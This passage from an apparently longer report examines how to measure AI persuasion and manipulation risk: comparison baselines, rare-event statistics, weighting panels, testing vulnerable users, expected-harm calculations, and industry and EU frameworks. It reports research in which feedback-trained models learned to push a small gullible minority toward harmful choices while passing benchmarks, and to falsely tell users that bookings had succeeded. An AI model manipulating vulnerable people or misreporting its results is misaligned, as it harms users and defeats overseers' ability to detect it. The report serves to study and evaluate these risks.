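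A rating can predict one outcome but not another. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they had learned from the conversation. Across 15 versions of the AI, the answers correlated with the effect on attitudes (0.87) but not with the effect on signatures (−0.15, indistinguishable from zero). Researchers could reasonably use such a question to choose between drafts of an argument, but not to estimate how many people would act on it.

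Participants' impressions are even less useful for detecting deception, because a deception that people notice has usually failed. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

### Which baseline answers which question

Suppose researchers instruct a chatbot to sell a worthless supplement, and 18% of the people who talk to it buy one. They also randomly assign other participants to four comparison groups.

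| Comparison group | Share who buy | AI's lead | What the lead measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 4% | 14 points | Total effect of the conversation |
| Written page with the same arguments | 10% | 8 points | Effect of conversing instead of reading |
| Human salesperson | 15% | 3 points | Added effect of using AI instead of a person |
| Same model with no sales goal | 6% | 12 points | Effect of instructing the model to sell |

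Using the same 18% figure, one newspaper could correctly report that the chatbot made people four and a half times as likely to buy, and another could correctly report that it was only slightly better than a salesperson.

The *no-contact* group shows what people would have done anyway. Comparing against a group that has a neutral chat isolates the effect of the persuasive content, but leaves out any influence that comes from the chatbot being pleasant to talk to.

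*Static information* isolates the effect of conversation only if it contains the same arguments. Google DeepMind's information cards differed from its chatbot in content, authorship and format, so comparing the two can't fully separate these influences. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes a closer match in an experiment on conspiracy beliefs. Some participants had a three-round conversation with GPT-5.2, some read a single message that the same model had tailored to their reasons for believing, and the rest chatted with it about an unrelated subject. The first two groups differed mainly in whether people could reply, although the conversation also gave the model more room for arguments.

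Comparing AI with a *human persuader* or current practice shows what AI adds. Chen and colleagues note that without such a comparison, we can't tell whether AI poses more risk than people already do. The right comparison is whatever the operator would otherwise have used. For a political campaign, that may be an advertisement, which is why they included one in their 2026 test. For a romance scam, it would be a worker who has practiced the script for months, but few researchers can recruit one.

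Comparison with the *same model without a goal* shows the effect of the operator's instructions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes an experiment with 616 people who discussed feminism. Some spoke aloud with GPT-4o after researchers told it to maintain that feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Others talked to the same model with no assigned position, and a control group recorded their views without talking to an AI. Comparing the last two groups shows whether an ordinary conversation with the model shifts opinion. In the invented sales test, the model with no goal raised purchases from 4% to 6%. The instruction added another 12 points, for a total effect of 14.

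DeepMind's study had no such group among its human participants, so the difference between its two AI groups measures only the effect of adding manipulative instructions to an existing attempt to persuade.

Which lead to use in a risk estimate depends on what the AI conversations replace. If AI takes over conversations that salespeople would have had anyway, it adds 3 buyers per 100 conversations. If it reaches people whom nobody would have contacted, it adds 14. If 30% of its conversations are replacements and 70% are new, it adds an average of 10.7 buyers per 100 conversations (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 14). Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion, and a persuasion experiment can't measure that.

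### The objection to human baselines

Critics can object that a strong human baseline makes serious harm look trivial. In the invented test, the chatbot led the human baseline by only 3 points, but it caused 14 people in every 100 to buy a worthless supplement. The lead also depends on which people the AI is compared with. The AI's lead over champion debaters was little more than half its lead over ordinary online workers, though it was equally persuasive in both comparisons. A company could therefore make its model look safer by comparing it with better debaters.

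Equal success rates are also less reassuring if AI makes more contacts than people do. Suppose the chatbot sold to 15% of people, the same as the salesperson. A salesperson who talked to 1,000 people would gain 110 buyers beyond the 4% who buy anyway. A chatbot that talked to 10,000 people would gain 1,100, even though it was no more successful per conversation.

There is still a good case for the human comparison, because without it any effective advertisement would look like evidence of a new danger. If a government banned the chatbot and the company went back to using salespeople for the same conversations, buyers would fall by 3 per 100. A policymaker who saw only the total effect would expect a fall of 14.

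A test should report both the AI's total effect and its lead over human persuaders, which requires a no-contact group and a human-persuader group alongside the AI group. If space or money is short, the total effect is more important to publish because others can multiply it by exposure. They can also estimate the lead by subtracting a human effect measured elsewhere, provided that the participants and materials are similar. They can't recover the total effect from the lead alone.

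### When successes are rare

The most harmful outcomes may be too rare for an ordinary experiment to detect. If a test of n independent contacts produces no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from asking which rate p would leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no successes in 300 conversations, the 95% upper bound is 1%. With none in 3,000, it is 0.1%, which would still allow up to 10,000 successes in 10 million conversations. Calling such a test proof of safety would be wrong, but so would treating the upper bound as the likely rate.

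Comparing two rare rates takes far more data. The usual approximation for the number of contacts needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that four out of five such tests would detect the difference.

| Rates to tell apart | Contacts needed per group |
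|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000 | About 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000 | About 235,000 |

The rate doubles in every row, but each tenfold drop in the rates requires about ten times as many contacts. At one in 1,000, a group of 23,500 would produce only about 23 successes. The experiments with debaters and canvassers combined had fewer conversations than one such group. Repeated conversations with the same people raise the requirement further, so with five per person and a design effect of 2.2, each group would need about 51,700 conversations with 10,300 people.

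Researchers can reduce the cost of a study by measuring a more common step toward harm, such as sharing personal details, and then estimating separately how often that step leads to a loss. This works only if whatever increases the first step also increases the loss. That may not hold, since in the petition experiments effects on attitudes did not predict effects on signatures. Researchers can also find rare events in the large number of conversations recorded by deployed systems but, as in Anthropic's study of Claude, they usually can't determine from these records what the chatbot caused.

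### Ethical limits and stand-ins

Akbulut and colleagues call it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they looked for small, apparent losses as a sign of larger risks. In their finance test, participants thought they could invest a bonus, which might double, stay the same or halve depending on a replay of past market prices, but no investment took place. Afterwards, participants had to watch a video, read an explanation and pass a quiz to show they understood what had been made up.

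| Harm of interest | Stand-in | What the stand-in may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Losing savings | Giving up part of a bonus | People may guard their own savings more carefully |
| Revealing a password | Typing into a harmless copy of a website | Whether a bank or employer would have stopped the loss |
| Holding a false belief for months | Hearing a false claim, then a correction | How long the belief would have lasted |
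| Becoming dependent on a chatbot | Four weeks of monitored conversations | Longer or heavier use, and use by people in crisis |

These stand-ins also involve less harm than the law addresses. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An ethical experiment must stay below that level, so it can provide evidence about such harm but can't demonstrate it directly.

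Varying the stakes gives some idea of whether results would carry over to larger sums. In the first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave participants bonuses of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. The AI raised donations by 8 pence on average, and by 12 pence among people with the two larger bonuses. That is roughly 4% of the larger bonuses, against 4.9% of the bonus overall, so the effect did not fall sharply as a share of the bonus when the stakes rose. But a trend over such a small range can't show what would happen if someone had £4,000 of savings at stake.

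Researchers who plant a false belief should correct it before participants leave, but then they can't measure how long it would have lasted. Costello and colleagues found that corrections could reverse the effect of conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, which is evidence that this kind of test can be done responsibly. To estimate persistence, researchers can measure how long changes in policy opinions last and assume that false beliefs fade at a similar rate. Leaving policy opinions uncorrected for months carries much less risk of harm. The assumption may be wrong if people hear false beliefs contradicted more often in daily life than policy opinions.

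Covert field tests avoid the artificial setting, but their participants haven't consented. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the persuasive tactics that AI accounts used in one such test, the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Linch accepts that the experiment was unethical but argues that this made it more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion won't follow ethical rules either. This is a good reason to expect laboratory tests to understate what an unscrupulous operator could achieve. It doesn't justify repeating the experiment, because participants can agree in advance to a study that may deceive them without being told when or how.

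Test data can also create a risk. Hackenburg and colleagues published their measurements and 24 sample conversations from the experiments with debaters and canvassers, but withheld the other transcripts. Many of those transcripts contained personal information, and conversations labeled by how much each one changed someone's mind could help train a more persuasive model.

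## Whom to test, and how to get from a test result to population risk

This kind of test gives a success rate for its participants. To estimate the risk to a population, researchers also need to know how the participants differ from the system's users and how often each kind of user will encounter a manipulation attempt.

Test participants usually come from a paid online panel, while the system's users will range from people who try it once to people who talk to it every day. The people it could most easily harm may be a small minority of those users, such as lonely people who treat a chatbot as their main confidant. A rate measured in a panel may therefore be wrong for users as a whole, and even an accurate average for users may be far too low for that minority.

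### How panels differ from users

Panel members probably follow a chatbot's arguments more closely than the public would. Attention checks give them a reason to concentrate, and in Chen and colleagues' 2025 cost study they engaged more willingly than people recruited through Meta ads. The effect of using a panel on fraud estimates is harder to guess. People who do paid tasks online may have seen more scams than most, and the careless people whom attention checks remove may be the ones who miss warning signs.

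A panel's existing opinions also affect the result. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their most persuasive setup would have a much larger effect on people who disagreed at the start. Two panels with different politics could therefore give quite different results for the same model.

Panels are probably an even worse guide to heavy chatbot users, who may already trust the system. Researchers can ask panel members how often they use chatbots, but people who talk to one for hours a day may never have joined a panel. The developer is better able to find them because it records how much each account uses the product.

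### What weighting can and cannot correct

Researchers can correct for some differences between a sample and the system's users by giving more weight to participants from underrepresented groups. Suppose 80% of a panel is under 50, compared with 55% of users. A manipulation attempt succeeds with 4% of the younger participants and 8% of the older ones, so the unweighted success rate is 4.8%. Weighting each age group by its share of users gives 0.55 × 4% + 0.45 × 8%, or 5.8%.

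The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because the 20% of participants who are older now account for 45% of the total weight. Each older participant has a weight of 0.45 ÷ 0.20 = 2.25, and each younger one has a weight of 0.55 ÷ 0.80 = 0.69. With these weights, 1,000 participants give about as much information as 720 unweighted ones.

Weighting works if, within each group, people in the panel respond like people outside it. In the next invented example they don't, because people who confide in a chatbot every day are easier to fool and less likely to join a panel.

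| | Confide in a chatbot daily | Everyone else | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 4% | |
| Share of the panel | 2% | 98% | 4.3% |
| Share of users | 10% | 90% | 5.6% |

If this habit is equally common at every age, weighting by age leaves the estimate at 4.3%. Adding sex, education and region would not help unless one of them correlated with the habit. A researcher who had asked about the habit could weight by it, but a panel of 1,000 would include only about 20 people who have it. They would represent a tenth of all users, and the margin of error on their success rate would be about 18 percentage points.

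### When a model manipulates only a few people

Even in a perfectly representative sample, the average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a health chatbot lowers the chance of a bad decision by 1 percentage point for 98% of users and raises it by 30 points for the other 2%. The average chance of a bad decision falls by about 0.4 points, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that the chatbot helps.

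Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how ordinary training could produce a model like this without anyone telling it to manipulate people. Developers have a commercial interest in training chatbots on users' ratings, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, which are free to collect. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model answered messages, another AI model rated the answers as a user might, and training made well-rated answers more likely.

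In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to simulated users with a harmful temptation, such as drug use. At first, every user rewarded answers that encouraged the temptation, and the model learned to give such answers within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made most users "non-gameable", meaning that they did not reward harmful answers. The background text for these users suggested independence, while the text for the "gameable" ones suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their temptations, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the text did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

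If 2% of users are gameable, a test with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of including none of them. A test with 1,000 would include about 20, but if the model harmed half of them, the overall rate of harm would be only 1%. Published benchmarks would not have revealed the problem either. After training with 2% gameable users, the therapy model scored no differently from the original model on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users).

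The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing standard safety data into the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, so the model looked safer than it was. In another setting, where the model booked tickets with a faulty tool, it had learned to lie that bookings had succeeded. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the lies, but the model began steering people away from booking at all.

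Similar harmful behavior emerged when the researchers trained several of Google's Gemma-2 models, so it is not limited to Llama. However, the experiments used simulated users, and the researchers chose to make some of them reward harmful answers. The results therefore show that a model can learn to find an exploitable minority if one exists and the model can recognize it, but not how large that minority is among real users or how badly its members would be harmed. The closest evidence from real people is a study by Wen and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues cite. It found that training on human ratings can teach models to mislead their raters in lower-stakes tasks.

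A tester can look for this kind of targeting by giving the model the same request from users with different backgrounds. Williams and colleagues did this with two users whose descriptions differed only in their character traits, and the trained model gave them very different advice. The comparison is easy to run, but the tester has to guess which traits matter and might miss a cue that the model has learned to respond to.

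### Testing vulnerable people on purpose

If 2% of users are much easier to harm than the rest, a random sample is an inefficient way to study them. A sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, so an estimated manipulation success rate of 10% within the group would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Recruiting 500 of them reduces this to less than 3 points. Researchers can then give the group a weight of 2% when averaging over all users.

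Such a test would expose the people least able to cope with manipulation to more of it. Some of them could not give meaningful consent. Some of those who fell for the staged government call in Chicago had dementia, and nobody had agreed to the call. A poor or isolated person may also find it harder to refuse a paid study. But if researchers exclude vulnerable people from every test, they will first encounter the system after its release, without anyone checking on them afterwards.

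Several safeguards can reduce the risk:

- Start with participants who are unlikely to suffer harm, and move on to more vulnerable groups only if the early results are mild.
- Exclude people in a current crisis, and let participants name a relative or friend whom the researchers can contact.
- Agree in advance on a result that would stop the study.
- Correct any false claim before the participant leaves, check that they understood the correction, and call them again later.

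Researchers can also test a protection instead of an attack. In the "Fraud Fighter" trial, people who had already mailed money to scammers received warnings, so the experiment left nobody worse off. A developer could assign some heavy users to a more cautious version of its chatbot and compare them with users of the existing version. This would estimate how much harm the added caution prevents, but not the harm that both versions cause.

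Researchers also have to decide who counts as vulnerable. The EU's AI Act restricts systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, and *Recital 29* gives people living in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities as examples. These categories help legislators, but a tester who sampled only from them could miss the people most susceptible to a particular system. In the surveys and phishing tests described earlier, the most susceptible age group depended on the type of scam. Testers would do better to choose groups partly from the results of a first, broad test and then confirm any difference with new participants, because the highest rate among 20 small groups may be high by chance.

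### AI models as test subjects

Simulated people avoid most of these ethical problems, and a developer can run thousands of conversations with them overnight. They are most useful for measuring propensity, because only the tested model's conversation partner is artificial. Even so, in Google DeepMind's study, Gemini used manipulative tactics more than twice as often with simulated users as with human participants.

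The size of that error might allow a rough correction. When Gemini had instructions to manipulate, its rate was 2.1 times as high with simulated users as with people. Dividing the 22.3% found with simulated users in the hidden-goal condition by 2.1 gives about 10.5%, fairly close to the 8.8% found with people. When Gemini was only helping users decide, the same correction would reduce the measured rate from 1.9% to about 0.9%. But that condition had no human participants, and the ratio may differ when the model isn't trying to persuade anyone.

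Tests on simulated people give much weaker evidence of efficacy, because they measure a change in what another AI model writes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) counted persuasion as successful when a model caused significant shifts in "human or model opinions". It put most of the 18 models it tested in a "yellow zone" for persuasion and manipulation, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. The reason it gave was the models' effective influence on humans. To the extent that the score comes from changes in models' opinions, it doesn't support a claim about humans.

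There are good reasons to expect simulated users to respond differently from real people. Earlier studies cited by Williams and colleagues found that language models tend to confirm the other party's beliefs, so a simulated voter may accept an argument that a real one would ignore. A simulated user also has no money at stake, doesn't get bored, and leaves the chat only if the researchers program it to. The choice of model matters too. Williams and colleagues simulated most of their users with Llama but used GPT-4o-mini in one setting because Llama's behavior there wasn't realistic enough.

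A developer that wants to use simulated people to measure efficacy should first run the same test on simulated and real people. If the simulated people rank ten versions of a chatbot in the same order as real people do, they can help choose which version to study further. They would also have to match the size of the effect in each group of users to replace human participants in a risk estimate.

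### From a success rate to a number of people

Once researchers have a rate for each group, they can estimate the total harm in a given period by adding up the groups:

expected harm = Σ N × c × a × (s − b) × h.

- N is the number of people in the group.
- c is the number of conversations each of them has in the period.
- a is the share of those conversations that contain an attempt, so c × a is the group's exposure.
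- s is the success rate per contact, and b is the rate at which the same outcome would happen without the AI.
- h is the average harm per success.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and tries to sell something worthless in every conversation, so every conversation is a contact. The figures are invented.

| | Light users | Heavy users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 million | 5 million | 100 million |
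| Contacts per person per year | 1 | 40 | 2.95 |
| Total contacts | 95 million | 200 million | 295 million |
| Extra risk per contact (s − b) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.37% |
| Extra sales | 95,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,095,000 |

A company that tested only light users and applied their 0.1% extra risk to all 295 million contacts would predict 295,000 extra sales, about a quarter of the true number. A perfectly representative sample of users, with one conversation each, would do only slightly better. Because 95% of participants would be light users, the average extra risk would be 0.12%, which predicts 354,000 extra sales. This estimate is still too low because it ignores the covariance of exposure and susceptibility. Heavy users are more susceptible, and they are 5% of users but account for 68% of contacts. Weighting each participant by their yearly number of contacts would give the correct average of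 0.37%.

The share of conversations that contain an attempt can also differ between groups. Suppose the model behaves like the one Williams and colleagues trained, and makes an attempt in a tenth of its conversations with heavy users and in none with light users. It would then make 100,000 extra sales, but a tester who approached it as a light user would see no attempts and predict no extra sales.

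The calculation assumes that the 40th contact is as risky as the first. If heavy users learned from experience, and their extra risk per contact fell from 0.5% to 0.1% after ten contacts, they would account for 400,000 extra sales instead of a million. There can also be fewer victims than sales, because one person can buy more than once. If the extra risk stayed at 0.5% per contact, and nobody would have bought the product otherwise, the million sales would involve about 910,000 different heavy users.

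For financial harm, h has to be the mean loss. If 99 buyers lose $50 each and one loses $20,000, the median loss is $50 but the mean is about $250. Multiplying the 1,095,000 sales by the median would give a total of $55 million instead of the true figure of about $273 million. For changes in belief, h should reflect how long they last. If a harm occurs only when someone still holds a false belief six months later, h should be based on the effect measured at six months. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, that effect was about a seventh of the immediate one.

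### Carrying the uncertainty through

Every factor in the formula is an estimate. Suppose the number of heavy users, their contacts per person and their extra risk could each plausibly be half or double the figure in the table. Multiplying the three lowest values gives 125,000 extra sales, and multiplying the three highest gives 8 million. That range is too wide, because the three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong by that much in the same direction.

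If the errors are independent, they combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, on a logarithmic scale. With kᵢ as the factor by which estimate i could be too high or too low, the factor for the product is

K = exp(√(Σ (ln kᵢ)²)).

Three factors of 2 give a K of 3.3 and a range of about 300,000 to 3.3 million for heavy users. For more complicated cases, researchers can have a computer draw a random value for each quantity, calculate the total, and repeat this thousands of times. The range is the middle 95% of the totals. This method can also handle correlated errors, which would occur if the survey that missed the heaviest users also missed the most susceptible ones.

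A developer could narrow the range to between 500,000 and 2 million by checking its own records for how many heavy users it has and how often they use the chatbot. The only remaining uncertainty would be in the extra risk.

The hardest factor to estimate is how much of an experimental effect remains in ordinary life. When Chen and colleagues asked academics and campaign practitioners about video ads, their guesses ranged from 1% to 60%. If we used that range for the chatbot, we would multiply the central estimate by about 8%, the range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale. With the other three uncertainties included, the result would be about 77,000 extra sales among heavy users, with a range of 7,000 to 830,000. Testing more panel members would barely narrow this range. A small field trial comparing the same manipulation attempt inside and outside the laboratory would be more useful.

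A range this wide can still support a decision. The developer should change the chatbot if even 7,000 extra sales would be unacceptable, and can wait for better evidence if 830,000 would be tolerable.

### What current rules require

Companies and regulators set their thresholds with different quantities in mind. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must always assess. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks, but the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to meet legal requirements, covers harmful manipulation again.

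| Document | Capability | Propensity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Defines the threshold | Not part of the manipulation threshold | Part of the threshold's wording |
| European Commission, 2025 code | Must define the risk tiers | Optional in the tiers | Signatories must estimate it separately |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No threshold for persuasion | No threshold | Persuasion excluded under a test of severity and other criteria |
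| OpenAI, 2026 | No tiers listed for manipulation | None listed | Method still at an early stage |

#### Google DeepMind's threshold

A model reaches the threshold if it can substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale." A footnote defines "additional" relative to a world without generative AI. Capability alone is therefore not enough, but the framework doesn't quantify a substantial change or a severe scale.

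Expected harm depends on exposure, but the framework mentions the scale of deployment only for the company's assessment of a model that has already reached a threshold. A model that reaches no threshold counts as an acceptable risk. In the invented example, an extra risk of 0.5% per contact would hardly count as a substantial change in behavior, so the company might release the chatbot without multiplying that risk by 200 million contacts.

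One practical reason to start with capability is that nobody knows before release how many people will use a model, and its audience can grow tenfold in a year while its capability stays the same. A company could calculate in advance how many contacts would make a measured success rate unacceptable, and review the model when the number of contacts approaches that threshold.

The later assessment also changes the baseline to include what other public models can do, on the grounds that releasing one more similar model adds little risk. If ten companies reasoned this way about equally persuasive models, each could be right that its own release made little difference, but the ten releases together might do a great deal of harm.

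#### The European code

The code comes closest to requiring a projection. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behavior or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. The estimate can be quantitative, such as a percentage range multiplied by a range of damage in euros, or purely qualitative, such as "moderate". The code lists a model's number of users, its tendency to manipulate and the vulnerability of the people around it as possible sources of risk. These are most of the factors in the formula, but the code does not specify how to combine them.

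The code also requires evaluations to have "external validity", which it defines as being a good guide to *model* behavior outside the test. For persuasion, people's behavior matters just as much. A test could reproduce exactly what a chatbot says in ordinary use and still give the wrong success rate because its participants were panel members. For vulnerable groups, the code suggests gathering information through interviews, surveys and community consultations, but it does not specifically require signatories to test models on these groups.

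Some of the code's exemptions are a weak point. A signatory can skip independent outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. It shows this partly with scores on quick benchmarks, but the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues produced did not change the model's benchmark scores. The code also requires that no known difference between the models could foreseeably increase the risk, so a company that has begun training on user ratings should consider whether the exemption still applies.

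Signatories are still working out how to apply these rules. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where they discussed realistic scenarios to guide tests. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that a later meeting, in July, covered how data on real-world use could complement pre-release tests. Such data could show how many users and conversations there are, which a persuasion experiment can't.

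The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques depends on significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, but the threshold for breaking it is high. The recital quoted earlier includes harms that build up over time, which a test of a single conversation would miss.

#### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

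In April 2025, OpenAI limited its tracked categories to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion does not fit the criteria, without specifying which ones it fails, and that many of the risks of persuasion need societal solutions. It said it would instead rely on banning the use of its products for political campaigning and on investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the new framework and that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion.

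The definition of severity excludes most of the harms in this field. In the invented example, the 1,095,000 sales would have to cost buyers over $180,000 each to reach $200 billion. The criterion of immediacy also fits persuasion badly, since false beliefs usually cause harm slowly and people can often correct them. OpenAI's decision is consistent with a framework for catastrophes, but it doesn't show that AI persuasion causes little harm.

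In the 2026 document, OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks in the European code, but says it is still developing a way to do so for manipulation. The code requires such an estimate for each risk, and measurable tiers for manipulation in particular. The document lists no tiers, but it is a public summary and the full version may include them.

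OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than testing models beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, whose success depends largely on finding an audience. Monitoring can also show how many people use a model and how often it makes an attempt. But conversation records rarely show what a chatbot caused, so a developer can't use them to estimate the difference between s and b. That requires an experiment, either before release or with randomly chosen users afterwards.
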